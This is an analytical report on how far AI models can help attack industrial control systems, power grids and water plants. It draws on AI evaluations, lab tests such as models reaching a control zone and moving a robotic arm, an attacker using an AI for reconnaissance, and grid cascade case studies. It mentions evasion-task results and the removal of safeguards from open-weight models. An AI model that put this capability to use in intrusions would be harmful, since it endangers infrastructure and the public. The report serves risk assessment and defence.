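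The equipment beyond the boundary is old and varied. An office might run hundreds of nearly identical computers, while a plant may have controllers from several makers and decades, each with its own programming software. *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists other ways such sites differ from the settings AI security researchers usually assume: plants run continuously, offer few opportunities for testing, and depend on precise timing for safety.

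These conditions hinder both operators and attackers. Operators can't stop a plant for every security update, so known flaws stay unpatched for a long time. Attackers can't experiment freely, because an unexpected command may disrupt the equipment and alert staff. That would ruin a plan to stay hidden, though an attacker who only wants disruption might be satisfied.

An intruder who reaches a controller still has to understand the physical process. The same kind of command might open a valve, start a fan or silence an alarm, depending on how an engineer wired and programmed that site. Closing a valve may achieve nothing if water can flow through a parallel pipe. Well-resourced groups spend months learning these details. According to SecurityBrief, the industrial security firm Dragos found that a group it calls KAMACITE scanned "entire control loops" in American industrial devices between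 March and July 2025. A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and the valve or motor that the controller adjusts. Even an attacker who understands the loop may be blocked by a safety system, such as a pressure relief valve that opens without any computer.

### Sites without the barrier

Many sites lack most of this protection. A small utility may connect a controller directly to the internet so one technician can look after several pumping stations without driving to each. If nobody has changed the factory password, anyone who finds the controller can log in.

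According to American agencies, a group they believe is affiliated with Iran has attacked PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that the attackers did not need to exploit a software flaw because they could reach the controllers over the internet.

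Small utilities often lack the money and staff to correct this well-known weakness. During the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, but it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*).

### Attacks on simulated networks

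AISI, the British institute, uses two simulated networks to test whether an AI model can carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's IT network, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI has given two estimates of how long a human expert would need, 14 hours and 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven steps.

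Models released up to February 2026 could not finish either attack scenario. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to take over the company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish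 Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and luck alone could explain the rise from three to six. The tests do show that a model can complete such an attack without human help. In a long attack, small improvements at each step also make a large difference to the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% to finish six.

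Attackers can get some of this performance by paying for more computation. Models got further when AISI let them process more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. A run of 100 million tokens with one of Anthropic's earlier models cost about $85.

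Both networks were much easier targets than a well-run plant's network. Each attack began after someone had gained access. The networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for its then unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber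 tools* (2026) reported that the company had concluded that Astra had reached it, the first model to do so.

The grade concerns breaking into computers, and neither condition requires a model to understand a turbine or get past a mechanical safety device. A Critical model is more likely to get through a plant's firewall, but the grade is no evidence that it could damage the plant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also attributes the hacking ability to Astra "with the right tools and access". The company initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers.

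*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on it. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition, which refers to hardened systems in both conditions, unless the two companies define "hardened" differently.

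In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded 52% of the time on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, while scores for the other skills rose sharply. The evasion result may matter more for industrial sites than those gains, because an intruder who needs weeks inside a monitored plant to learn the process has to avoid detection throughout.

### Attacks on real equipment in a laboratory

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI in conditions closer to those of a working plant. In an isolated laboratory in Virginia, it connected hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in separated zones like those of a factory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company used two leading models, which it declined to name. Booz Allen gave the models general directions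 and the network's boundaries, but no engineering documents or advanced guidance on industrial equipment.

The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the network's outer edge to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. A third result was that a single supervisory gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An intruder there could have sent commands to all of them while showing the operators false readings.

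Firewalls, separated zones and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a switch to local control prevented a remote motor start in one run. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes how the models often found another way. They mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' ordinary functions, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The main change was speed, because one run combined work that had previously taken several specialists days.

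The test shows that an AI can work out a good deal about unfamiliar industrial equipment from the network alone. It is weaker evidence that an AI could cause damage, because people had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, and moving an arm in a controlled way falls far short of wrecking a machine that has its own protection. One model identified a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers during an electrical fault, and proposed a way that might give an intruder control of it. Such control would be serious in a real substation, but the model did not demonstrate it. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that the company published a separate index of AI hacking threats alongside a security product.

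Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack from one PLC to another. They crashed the second device and ran their own code on it, but only with a lot of expert help and more than $500 of computing in the final stage alone. When they tried to extend the attack, they ruined the controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* quotes their conclusion that criminals have easier options for now. But $500 is very little for a government, and a ruined controller might be good enough for an attacker who wanted to stop a pump rather than keep using the device.

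### The Frenos study: plans without execution

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published the largest of these tests. It measured how well AI models can plan attacks, not whether they can carry them out, although many news outlets presented it in headlines as evidence that AI can attack power and water systems. Researchers gave each of 10 models information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the available actions and an objective. The model had to put the actions in order, and the researchers used a simulator to check whether that sequence would achieve the objective.

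Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulator runs. The success rates of around 90% therefore apply to a small part of the 17,000 tests that news reports mention alongside them.

Press accounts were confusing about which models did well. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that three of the 10 models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that the researchers considered "at the frontier" succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Both groups were frontier models, according to the breakdown in Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, but a reader of Sabin's article could easily conclude that the most advanced models did worst.

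| Models tested by Frenos | Success rate for attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Better of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Better of two American open-weight models | 5.2% |

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. Frenos did not name any of the 10 models, so outsiders cannot tell why the six frontier models split into two groups so far apart. But an open-weight model beat three of those six, so a model that is more advanced in general is not necessarily better at this task.

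The models sometimes skipped a necessary step or assumed access that the attacker did not have. These errors would probably matter most in a real plant, where a missing step stops the attack. Frenos says its setup was fairly simple and better tools might raise the scores. Frenos did not show that any model could find a real target, get in and carry out the plan.

Frenos also sells an AI platform that looks for exploitable weaknesses in industrial networks, so it gains customers if operators fear AI-planned attacks. This is a reason for an independent group to repeat the test with named models, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. The company published its low scores along with its high ones.

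### The attacks of 2026

The best-documented use of AI near industrial controls was an attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026, part of an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. Dragos, which investigated, found that the attacker relied mainly on Claude to survey the networks. The AI identified a management interface at the utility as a possible route to the systems that control its machinery, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. The AI saved the attacker time and reduced the expertise needed to choose a target and plan an approach, but it did not invent a new way of breaking in.

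The American attacks did have physical effects. Attackers targeted more than 100 water facilities in July, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Over about six months, attackers disrupted utilities in at least seven states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Officials in some towns advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The effects remained limited, and whether such disruption became a catastrophe would depend on how long the outage lasted and how far it spread.

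It is harder to establish whether AI played a part in these attacks. On 19 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. Sabin reports that the same type of device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. Yet in October Help Net Security wrote that nobody had publicly attributed any of the disruptions to AI. The warning establishes that attackers used AI-written code against this equipment, but it doesn't show whether that code caused the flooding or loss of pressure at any particular utility, or whether the attackers could have managed without it.

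There is no public evidence that hackers used AI against the British power plant. The Telegraph reported in August that hackers backed by Iran had broken into the plant in July and that it shut down for four days. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. An expert at the security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were responsible for the British and American incidents. Even if he is right, they may not have used the same script in Britain, and in late August it was still unclear which devices they had reached.

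Headlines about these cases are misleading. Investigators traced the AI's work in detail in one case, and there the attacker did not reach the controls. Where there was physical damage, exposed equipment and ordinary hacking may be enough to explain it.

### Scarce knowledge and difficult execution

Some people expect AI to make industrial attacks much more common because it can supply knowledge of the equipment that few people have. Attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could do much with it. A model trained on the manuals can now explain an unfamiliar device at once. Kaspersky, a security company, adds that industrial firms are putting their own engineering problems to public AI models, and it expects attackers to benefit eventually from the knowledge that accumulates there. This is speculative, since the models' makers would have to train on those conversations,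 but the general point doesn't depend on it, because Booz Allen's models did well with no engineering documents at all.

AI also changes which targets are worth the effort. The Center for AI Safety summarises an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, of why American wastewater systems were hard to attack on a large scale. Each plant serves a small area, so a human team would need a lot of time to cause little disruption. If software does most of the searching and adapting, attackers can try many plants at once. This could increase the number of incidents without any single attack becoming more sophisticated, which is roughly what happened in July, whether or not the attackers used AI.

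The opposing view is that the hardest work comes after the planning. Frenos's models started with a description of the target and a list of possible actions, and AISI's models started inside undefended networks. In a real plant, the description may be wrong or the drawings 10 years out of date, and an operator may notice a strange reading and switch to manual control. Forescout's experts accidentally destroyed the controller even though they had it on a bench and could try repeatedly.

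Much of the disagreement comes from not separating general industrial knowledge from knowledge of a particular site. Models are good at the general kind, such as how a certain make of controller works. Site knowledge, such as which tank overflows first, is found in local files, on the network and among the staff. An intruder can steal the files, and Booz Allen's test suggests that a model can infer some of the rest. But nobody has shown an AI learning a large working plant well enough to damage it despite its safety systems.

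An attacker needs little local knowledge to stop pumps or upset the pressure at a utility with an exposed controller, and AI probably helps a good deal with such attacks. Breaking large equipment takes far more local knowledge. The evidence is therefore stronger for an increase in crude disruption at weakly protected sites than for an AI quietly preparing to wreck many well-protected ones.

Restrictions on the leading models will delay misuse for only a limited time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, and the developer can't withdraw it. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match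 the large jump made by Mythos Preview. The result also concerns hacking in general, so the gap for industrial attacks could be longer or shorter.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use the time before such models become freely available, and some have started. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers had models search the institute's own research platform for weak settings. Dragos had been studying attackers' use of models, and it also used the same models against itself. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced security functions after the first group of testers. In a plant, a model could check the list of installed equipment against known flaws and recent alarms, a tedious job that small utilities rarely have the staff to do.

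Defenders can give the model accurate drawings and passwords that an attacker would have to steal, and they can check its answers against the real equipment. But finding a weakness is quicker than removing it. An attacker can search thousands of sites at once for the same flaw, while each operator has to repair its own devices, often during one of a few planned shutdowns. Finding flaws faster may help attackers more at first, especially where a utility has nobody to act on the results.

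Operators of the most exposed sites can do a lot to protect them without AI by taking controllers off the public internet, changing factory passwords and practising manual operation. The US government has started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas to find and fix weaknesses at facilities. Officials intend to extend it nationally if it works.

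## Power and water: from a computer break-in to a long blackout

An intruder who takes over the controls of a substation can switch off the homes and businesses it supplies. The blackout can cover a whole country only if the failure spreads to equipment the intruder never touched, and it can last for weeks only if something stops crews from turning the power back on. Hackers have had little success at either. The best-documented attacks cut power to a few hundred thousand people for a few hours, whereas faults that no attacker caused have blacked out tens of millions.

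### How a grid stays in balance

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at any moment. Operators can see this balance in the grid's frequency, the number of cycles per second of its alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When demand drops, they speed up and the frequency rises.

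The more energy the machines hold, the more slowly the frequency changes. A rotating machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% loss of speed uses up about 2% of the energy. This is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial rate of change:

df/dt = −f0·ΔP / (2E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power suddenly lost, in megawatts (MW), and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021) gives a British example in which the machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds and a loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.125 Hz each second. The formula describes only the first moments after a loss, because other equipment soon responds.

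When the grid's frequency falls, batteries and reserve power stations automatically raise their output. If it keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers (load shedding). Other relays disconnect individual generators and lines before abnormal conditions can damage them. Because of these safety systems, a grid failure usually cuts off people's power but leaves most of the equipment intact. However, disconnecting a generator to protect it also increases the power shortfall on the rest of the grid.

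Many of these relays measure frequency or voltage locally and need no message from a control room, so an intruder who prevents control room operators from seeing the state of the grid does not thereby disable the relays.

### Britain's outage of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second and put the line back into service 20 seconds later, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's grid. Lightning had already tripped two other lines that afternoon without any loss of power.

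This time, small generators with a combined output of about 150 MW disconnected, as operators would expect after such a strike. The Hornsea offshore wind farm also cut its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down, removing another 244 MW. Neither should have reacted to the lightning. The total loss was 1,131 MW.

In National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the estimate of the stored energy just beforehand is 219,632 megawatt-seconds. That would have met the demand on the transmission grid, about 29,000 MW, for less than eight seconds. The formula gives the rate at which the frequency began to fall:

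50 × 1,131 / (2 × 219,632) ≈ 0.129 Hz per second

That is only just above 0.125 Hz per second, the rate at which relays disconnected many other small generators. The owners had installed these relays to detect when a generator was cut off from the main grid, but a fast fall in frequency across the whole country also set them off. National Grid ESO estimates that this removed another 350 MW, bringing the total loss to 1,481 MW within about a second. Simulations by MacIver and colleagues put the loss from these relays nearer 430 MW.

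Without the loss of the first 150 MW of small generators, the same formula gives 0.112 Hz per second, too slow to trigger the relays. MacIver and colleagues likewise found that removing the type of protection that disconnected those generators would probably have made the greatest difference to the event.

The operator was holding enough reserve to cover the loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss it had to plan for. The reserve stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford failed, removing another 210 MW when no reserve remained. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the lightning, relays disconnected 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back at 50 Hz less than four minutes later. Customers were without power for 15 to 45 minutes.

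The defences prevented a national blackout, but they worked much less well than designed. MacIver and colleagues estimate that the companies paid to provide reserve delivered only about 81% of it, and that full delivery would have kept everybody connected. Load shedding also removed much less demand than intended. According to official figures, the disconnected districts had been using 931 MW more than their own generators supplied to the grid, but disconnecting them reduced the load on the transmission grid by only about 330 MW, probably because many small generators went offline along with the customers.

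The secondary effects lasted longer than the outage. About 60 trains shut down when the grid frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to restart, which badly disrupted the evening rush hour.

The wind farm's failure is the part of the event most relevant to an attack. Its turbines used the manufacturer's standard settings, and their controllers all reacted incorrectly to the same disturbance within a fraction of a second. This common-mode failure helped start a cascading failure. The owner fixed the problem by updating the control software. An attacker could in principle use a harmful update to create such a problem at any wind farm with the same controllers.

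### How a local failure spreads, and where it stops

Britain's relays contained the failure by disconnecting about 3% of demand. Load shedding also started in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 but could not stop a complete blackout. About 60 million people lost power, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel concluded that many technical factors, none of them an attack, combined to cause the blackout.

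The main problem was voltage. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. Voltage rises when lines are lightly loaded. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power. Spanish and French operators had earlier damped oscillations on the grid, but their measures left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. At first it stayed within the permitted range.

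ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains why so little equipment was available to lower the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and conventional power stations did not provide effective support. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 pm, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

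At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected around Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 MW across several provinces, for a total of 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Each disconnection raised the voltage further because it removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and left some lines carrying less power. The higher voltage then triggered the protection on more generators.

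Load shedding was the wrong remedy for this kind of failure. It helps when there is too little power, because disconnecting customers reduces demand. It does not lower an excessive voltage and may raise it, because the lines then carry even less power.

At 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe. Alternating-current lines cannot safely join two grids in that condition, because power surges back and forth between them. Two seconds later, protective relays disconnected the lines to France and Morocco. The direct-current links to France, which can join grids that are out of step, tripped at 12:33:23, and the Iberian system collapsed, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The collapse came 26 seconds after the generators near Granada disconnected.

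The same separation protected the rest of Europe, where the only significant disruption was a brief one in a small area of south-west France. Cascades often stop where relays can disconnect the failing part and the grid on the other side can manage without it. This doesn't help people inside the failing part, who lose their neighbours' support when they need it most. A cascade would cross the boundary only if the relays failed or the neighbouring grid was already too weak to withstand the separation. An attacker could also start a separate failure on the other side, but would have to do much of the work twice.

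How far a failure spreads depends less on the size of the initial loss than on the state of the grid at that moment, including its reserves, its voltage and the settings of thousands of relays. The sabotage near Cologne in 2026 removed 4,200 MW, twice as much as the Iberian disconnections that preceded the collapse, but the wider German supply remained stable.

This means an attacker of modest strength could cause a cascade but would find it hard to plan one. The Iberian investigators had months and data from across the industry, but Digital Substation reports that they could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse because too few measuring devices were in place. An intruder would have to recognise such a weakness in the grid while it existed, or get lucky. A patient intruder could wait for a day when the grid is weak, though every extra week inside the network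 increases the risk of discovery.

The blackout was also short. Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout?* (2025) reports that almost the whole area was back to normal within 24 hours. Most of the equipment had disconnected and was still usable, so operators could restart it.

### Cyberattacks that cut off electricity

Hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In the first attack, a Russian military unit left over 200,000 people without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In the second, Russian hackers shut down part of Kyiv's power supply for about an hour. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says the 2016 attack affected 225,000 customers, but that figure is probably for the 2015 attack.

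The 2016 attack was shorter but more ambitious. The hackers' software automatically opened switches at a substation, then deleted files that operators needed to see and control the equipment. The hackers also tried to disable protective relays, which could have left lines exposed to damage when the power returned, but they failed because of mistakes in their code. Crews drove to the substation and closed the switches by hand while their control systems were still down.

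The hackers therefore completed much of the chain. They had a motive, reached the OT and caused a physical effect. But they did not set off a cascade or break the equipment, and the harm did not last because workers could restore power without the computers.

That last protection depends on people who can do the work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes human operators as a barrier between attackers and physical effects and as a source of resilience during and after an attack. If utilities replace some operators with AI, they may give attackers new ways in and have fewer people able to run a substation by hand.

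The first Ukrainian attack, carried out by a government's hacking unit, caused about as much disruption as the British outage, which was caused by a lightning strike. If "several hours" means six, 200,000 people in Ukraine lost power for a total of 1.2 million person-hours. Britain's 1.1 million customers lost it for a total of between 0.3 and 0.8 million customer-hours. The comparison is inexact because one customer can be a whole household.

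As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). A senior energy official told McDonnell that the danger was still growing because the grid is expanding to supply AI data centres, which gives adversaries more equipment to attack.

### Scenarios for a much larger blackout

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a far worse hypothetical attack. Hackers damage 50 generators in the eastern United States, cutting power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, DC. Lloyd's estimated the total cost at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, depending on the version of the scenario.

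According to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, the damaged generators in the middle version supply 18,000 MW, or 10% of capacity, and their loss brings down the whole grid. Operators take up to three days to restore half the power and 21 days to restore 90%. Businesses and households lose $130 billion directly. Including the effects on the wider economy over five years, the cost is $544 billion.

Lloyd's had experts design and review the attack but published only superficial details, so outsiders can check the economics more easily than the engineering. The LessWrong analysis accepts the scenario as a plausible starting point but questions its central steps. Damaging a generator is much harder than switching it off. Losing the damaged generators would bring down the whole grid only if many other things also went wrong, most likely when demand was high and reserves were low. Even then, operators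 might restore power within 24 hours using reserves and undamaged equipment.

In a 2007 test, American government researchers wrecked a generator by sending commands to its electrical switchgear. They had turned off its protective equipment beforehand, which a real attacker would have to do secretly, and the security company Dragos has questioned whether the method would work outside a controlled test. In 2009, an accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Russia killed 75 people and destroyed most of the plant. Operators had set the controls to unsafe levels, and the bolts holding down one turbine's cover were in poor condition. The accident shows how violently large machines can fail, but it depended partly on mechanical neglect that a hacker could not have caused.

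An attacker might prolong a blackout by breaking a few generators rather than 50. If nobody understood why they had failed, operators might hesitate to reconnect the others for fear of losing them too. The LessWrong analysis describes this as a more efficient approach for the attacker. Such hesitation seems plausible for a day or two, because caution would be sensible. Over several weeks, though, the pressure to restore power would grow, and operators could inspect the equipment, set relays by hand and reconnect one area at a time.

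The author wrote the post in two weeks and calls its conclusions tentative. The post's claim that the best AI models were far from able to help much with such an attack dates from 2024, the time of OpenAI's o1 model. The 2026 tests show that this claim is out of date on hacking, but they did not cover the destruction of protected grid equipment.

A more recent assessment comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI calculates that this is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

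By a rough calculation, a hundred million people without power for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 14,000 times the estimate for Ukraine in 2015. The Lloyd's scenario is almost exactly as large. In its middle version, 93 million people lose power for an average of about 7.7 days each by day 21, assuming that power returns steadily between the given dates and that the percentages apply equally to everyone.

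| Blackout | Number affected | Duration | Total time without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015: cyberattack | Over 200,000 people | Several hours | About 1.2 million person-hours, assuming six hours |
| Britain, 2019: lightning and equipment faults | 1.1 million customers | 15 to 45 minutes | 0.3 to 0.8 million customer-hours |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025: voltage failure | About 60 million people | Less than 24 hours for nearly everyone | At most about 1.4 billion person-hours |
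| Lloyd's middle scenario | 93 million people | Half restored in 3 days, 90% in 21 | About 17 billion person-hours |
| GovAI's scenario | About 100 million people | About a week | About 17 billion person-hours |

The two scenarios describe outages of the same size, so their direct costs are fairly close, at $130 billion and $100 billion. The much larger Lloyd's totals depend on how far the damage spreads through the economy in later years, which is harder to predict than the immediate losses.

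In the table, the Iberian blackout caused up to about 1,200 times as much disruption as the 2015 attack, and the two American scenarios are at least 12 times larger than the Iberian blackout. They affect less than twice as many people as it did, so most of the difference comes from how long they last.

### Why the largest attack is so difficult

GovAI examined two ways of causing the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascade of failures and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI found no single, narrow technical task that holds back either approach. The main constraint is the operational capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

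To cause a cascading blackout, one team has to get into the networks, another has to know what each site's relays and generators do, and someone has to make the effects coincide. To prolong it, the attackers also have to interfere with restoration after the blackout has alerted every utility in the country. A capable group might manage any of these tasks at one site, but doing them all at a hundred sites with different equipment and staff is much harder.

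This makes the risk from AI harder to test. If attackers lacked only one piece of knowledge, evaluators could test whether a model supplied it. But when the difficulty is coordination, a model can get better at every individual task without making the whole attack feasible, and no single test would show when that had changed. Whether AI agents can take over the coordination is a separate question that applies to every kind of infrastructure.

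*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models two acts of sabotage, each against a single power company, by leading cyber-capable institutions, the second-highest of RAND's five levels of attacker. One target is a regional American utility with about 500,000 customers. The other is a much larger company with 7 to 9 million customers, more than 230,000 kilometres of lines, and strong but uneven defences. In the larger attack, about a million customers lose power and 3,000 to 5,000 MW of demand disappears.

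So even a successful attack by a highly capable group on one of the country's largest utilities would cut off only about one in eight of its customers. If each customer represents two or three people, cutting off 100 million people would take roughly 33 to 50 such attacks. This crude estimate fits GovAI's "dozens to hundreds" of targets. Attackers could need fewer if one attack set off a cascade. Suddenly losing so much demand could push the grid's frequency up, and generators might disconnect in response. But the attackers would then have to prolong the blackout, because the Iberian case suggests that operators could otherwise restore power within a day.

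GovAI considers a $10 billion blackout qualitatively easier to cause than its larger scenario. At the same cost per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours, or 100 million people without power for 17 hours. That is close to the upper estimate for the Iberian blackout. The cost of a blackout does not rise in proportion to its length and differs between countries, but the comparison suggests a reason for GovAI's view. An attacker may only need to start a cascade to cause $10 billion of damage, but would also have to keep the power off to cause $100 billion. The American government estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion of damage. Most of that damage was in business computers, so NotPetya provides little evidence about grids.

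GovAI therefore argues that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to it. An AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to carry it out would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields, so a developer who waited for this warning might respond too late. The $10 billion scenario may be a more useful threshold.

The most capable governments may already be able to cause a long blackout. The United States reportedly prepared a plan, known as Nitro Zeus, to disable parts of Iran's grid along with its air defences and communications if nuclear negotiations failed. Nobody outside the government knows whether it would have worked, and officials had reasons to exaggerate it. GovAI is unsure whether AI would increase the risk from such governments, because fear of retaliation, rather than a lack of skill, seems to restrain them outside war.

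Some security experts are more worried. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), seven former officials and leading experts discuss what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several say utilities are vulnerable. The article argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by making existing methods faster and more widespread. That fits GovAI's analysis if the crisis is a blackout lasting hours. Speed helps less in causing a blackout lasting weeks, because the attackers have to keep defeating people who are repairing and isolating the equipment. With the capabilities demonstrated so far, AI-assisted criminals look unlikely to cause a blackout that long, and a short regional blackout caused by a capable government is much more plausible.

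### Could hackers poison the water?

An attack on a water treatment plant threatens people more directly, because they drink the water. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attackers could falsify sensor readings so that staff miss a dangerous mixture, or interrupt filtration so that contaminants enter the supply. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also lists poisoned water among the possible results of cyberattacks in principle. Both describe what is possible, but the harm depends on the plant's physical design.

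The size of a water plant's dosing pump limits how much of a treatment chemical an intruder can add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pump can deliver at most four times the normal amount. It can't exceed that even if an intruder enters a setting of 100 times normal. The amount of chemical in the tank also limits the overdose, and an operator can fit a mechanical stop or a smaller pump that no command can override.

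Storage tanks also limit the harm by diluting an overdose and delaying its arrival. If the overdose lasts two hours and the water mixes evenly in a tank that holds 24 hours' supply, the concentration rises to only 1.25 times normal, the average of two hours at four times the usual dose and 22 hours at the usual dose. Real tanks mix less evenly, and some plants have very little storage, but a tank gives staff time to close its outlet before most of the affected water reaches anyone.

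Pump limits do not protect against an attacker who stops filtration or disinfection, so the plant has to detect the missing treatment. Online instruments can sound an alarm when water becomes cloudy or contains too little disinfectant, and the controller can shut off the flow automatically. An intruder who controls both the instrument readings and the alarms could defeat these safeguards, which is why the scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues includes false readings.

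Testing by hand is harder to falsify remotely because a reading from a portable instrument does not pass through the plant's network. Samples from taps around the town can also reveal a problem that the plant missed. But staff take samples only at intervals, and a laboratory needs about a day to grow some of the bacteria. At a small plant with nobody present overnight, contaminated water could reach homes before anyone tested it. A separate sensor that closes a valve without using the main controller would reduce that risk.

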